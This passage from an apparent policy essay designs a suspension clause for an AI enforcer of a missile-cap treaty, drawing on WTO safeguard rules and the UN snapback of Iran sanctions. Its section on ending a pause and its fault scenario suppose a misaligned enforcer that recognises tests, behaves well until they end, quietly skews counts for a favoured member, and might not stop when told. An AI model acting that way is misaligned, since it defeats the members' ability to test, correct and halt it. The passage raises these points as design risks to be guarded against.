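The illustrative clause avoids most of this problem by fining only members that had no reasonable basis for their claim. Similarly, after a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one and, if so, whether that state should pay any of the cost. But somebody has to judge whether a claim was reasonable, and the members would probably disagree about that in the cases that mattered most.

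The clause could also limit repeated claims. The WTO's safeguards agreement lets a country reimpose a safeguard of 180 days or less on the same product only if at least a year has passed since it introduced the earlier one and it has used such safeguards on that product no more than twice in the previous five years. Similarly, a member whose claim the inspectors had rejected might have to wait a year before making another. Failed tests would still start a pause during that year, so the AI could be suspended if a fault recurred.

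### How a pause should end

The return of UN sanctions on Iran shows how much the default outcome can matter when states fail to agree. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran. If restoring them had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have vetoed it, as any of the Council's five permanent members can.

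The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) avoided this by requiring a vote to continue sanctions relief instead of a vote to end it. Once a participant in the deal reported that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions would return automatically, so a permanent member could use its veto to bring them back but not to block them.

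France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

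A panel of experts was supposed to monitor the restored sanctions, but its mandate would expire after a year unless the Council renewed it. On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to renew it and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The two governments had been unable to keep the sanctions off, which continued by default, but they could end the panel's mandate because it needed a vote to continue. The panel had never started work, since members had not approved its experts.

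Not everyone accepted that the automatically restored sanctions were valid. Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). In June 2026 the permanent members were still arguing over whether the sanctions existed. Liberia proposed that United Nations staff report on Iran in the meantime (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). By October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

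Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at a Washington research institute, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the return of the sanctions by whether governments recreated an expert panel to help enforce them. They have not done so, so by his standard the return of the sanctions has failed so far.

The members of the missile agreement could choose among three basic rules for ending a pause.

| Return rule | If the members cannot agree | Who benefits from a deadlock | Main danger |
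|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | The enforcer restarts on a fixed date | Members that want it running | It may restart with the same fault |
| Renewal by vote | The enforcer restarts unless enough members vote to extend the pause | Members that want it running, if an extension needs a large majority | A majority that dislikes enforcement can renew the pause indefinitely |
| Return only after repair | The enforcer stays off until inspectors approve the repair | Members that want it off | The inspectors may never be sure enough to approve it |

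Automatic expiry suits a pause that rests on one member's claim, because a government trying to escape a penalty gains little by delaying the inspectors if the enforcer will restart on the fourteenth day anyway. If a pause after a failed test also expired automatically, a member that profited from the fault could obstruct the repair and wait for the enforcer to restart. The illustrative clause therefore keeps the enforcer off after a failed test until the inspectors are satisfied.

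They should only have to show that the chance of a fault has fallen below the threshold that justified the pause, not prove that the system is sound, which nobody could do. In the numerical example, a failed test raises that chance to 27 percent. If the enforcer then passes a separate, equally accurate test, the chance falls to 3.7 percent, and the members should restart the enforcer.

This works much less well for misalignment, because a misaligned system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If the second test caught only half of such faults, passing it would reduce the chance of a fault only to 16 percent, and the enforcer would have to stay off. The inspectors might run more tests, but a system that could cheat on one test could probably cheat on similar ones. After a long enough pause, perhaps a year, the members would do better to build a replacement.

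Under *Resolution 2231*, a joint commission reviewed certain proposed nuclear sales to Iran, and its recommendations counted as approved unless the Security Council rejected them within five working days. The inspectors' approval of a repair could likewise take effect after five working days unless a majority of members rejected it, so that no single government could keep a repaired enforcer switched off.

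Whichever rule the members chose, the fallback inspectors should stay until the enforcer restarts, without needing a vote to renew their mandate. Otherwise a government that wanted to cheat could let the pause stand and block the renewal, much as Russia and China blocked the Iran panel.

### A real fault

Suppose a software update causes the enforcer to count a missile twice whenever a truck moves it between bases. The enforcer announces that it will seize deposits from two members in ten days. That week it fails a scheduled test in which the inspectors already know the correct count.

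After the failed test, the enforcer stops counting moving missiles and making any seizure that depends on those counts. The rest of the enforcer keeps working. Inspectors visit the bases and count the missiles by hand, while their colleagues rerun the recorded sensor data on separate computers and reproduce the error. Neither member loses its deposit. Engineers correct the update, the system passes a new test, and the members let the repair take effect after five working days.

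The clause works here because the mistake is visible in what the enforcer did. If the enforcer instead undercounted one favoured member's missiles by a few percent, and counted correctly in tests, the error might never set off an alarm. Suspension would also come too late if the enforcer could use force and had acted on the false count within minutes. And the clause works only if the system stops when its members tell it to, which a misaligned system might not do.

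### A false claim by a state facing sanctions

Now suppose a government has secretly built twelve more missiles than the cap allows. The enforcer detects them and announces that it will seize the government's deposit. The government requests a suspension, claiming that the enforcer has malfunctioned, but offers no evidence. The inspectors' office rejects the request, and the ten days continue to run.

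A more determined government might damage one of its own sensors and present the strange readings as evidence. It would get its pause, since the inspectors could not immediately tell sabotage from an accident. But its deposit would stay in escrow, other members would still be watching by satellite, and human inspectors would soon arrive at the factory. If it refused to admit them, the pause would lapse after 14 days and the seizure would go ahead. If they found the missiles, it would lose the deposit and pay for the pause.

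A government could still get what it wanted if it needed only two weeks. It might not be able to build many missiles in that time, but it could perhaps hide the twelve it had where the inspectors would not look. A powerful government might also stop caring about the deposit or the treaty, and then the clause would no longer restrain it.

### A disputed but lawful ruling

In the hardest case, the enforcer may have done nothing wrong. Suppose its published rules count any rocket able to carry a warhead more than 500 kilometres. One member converts 20 old missiles to launch satellites, but the enforcer still counts them, which puts the member over the cap. The member's government protests that nobody meant the treaty to cover satellite launchers, and independent lawyers disagree about whether the government is right.

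The inspectors find that the enforcer applied the rules as written, so they have no grounds under the clause to pause it. The government can take its dispute over the treaty's meaning to a tribunal, and the deposit stays in escrow until the tribunal decides. Without that option, every member that lost such a dispute would have a reason to call the ruling a malfunction.

The distinction becomes harder to maintain if such rulings accumulate. Each might be defensible, but together they might make the treaty stricter than the members had agreed to. The United States made roughly this complaint about the WTO's appeals court. Inspectors couldn't detect the problem by testing the enforcer, because they would have no agreed answer to compare with its own. Letting members vote to change a disputed rule for future cases would help, but a government that kept losing those votes might try to stop the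 enforcer by other means, such as refusing to pay for its electricity.

### Whether a pause would start a rush to cheat

One objection to any suspension clause is that a pause gives every member a reason to cheat at the same time. Even a government that would rather comply might start building missiles because it expected its rivals to do so, much as some currency pegs broke partly because speculators expected them to break.

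The strength of this objection depends on how much cheating the fallback inspectors can catch. In the example that introduced the AI enforcer, a government gained 10 by cheating and faced a penalty of 30 if caught, so the enforcer had to catch more than a third of all cheating to deter it. Human inspectors would have to do the same. If they caught 40 percent, the expected penalty would be 12, which is still enough to deter cheating, but if they caught only 25 percent, it would fall to 7.5 and a government would gain by cheating.

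Penalties imposed after a pause can make up some of the difference. The sensors keep recording during the pause, and the enforcer can examine the records once it is working again. If the inspectors caught 25 percent of cheating and the later examination caught a fifth of the rest, the total would again be 40 percent. The treaty could also double the penalty for cheating during a pause, if the members had placed large enough deposits in escrow. But examining the records later would help little if the fault that led to the pause was in the sensors.

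A short pause also leaves a government little time to rush to build missiles, because it would have to finish them after the enforcer had resumed monitoring. The danger is greater when the pause has no clear end, as might happen if the enforcer failed a test for misalignment.

The reply is weakest if governments expect their rivals to cheat, because each government's own missiles are then worth more to it. If cheating were worth 20 to each government instead of 10, the inspectors would have to catch two-thirds of it, which few inspectorates could promise. If the fault allowed it, the members would then be safer stopping only the seizures and leaving the enforcer to watch for missiles while people decided whom to punish.
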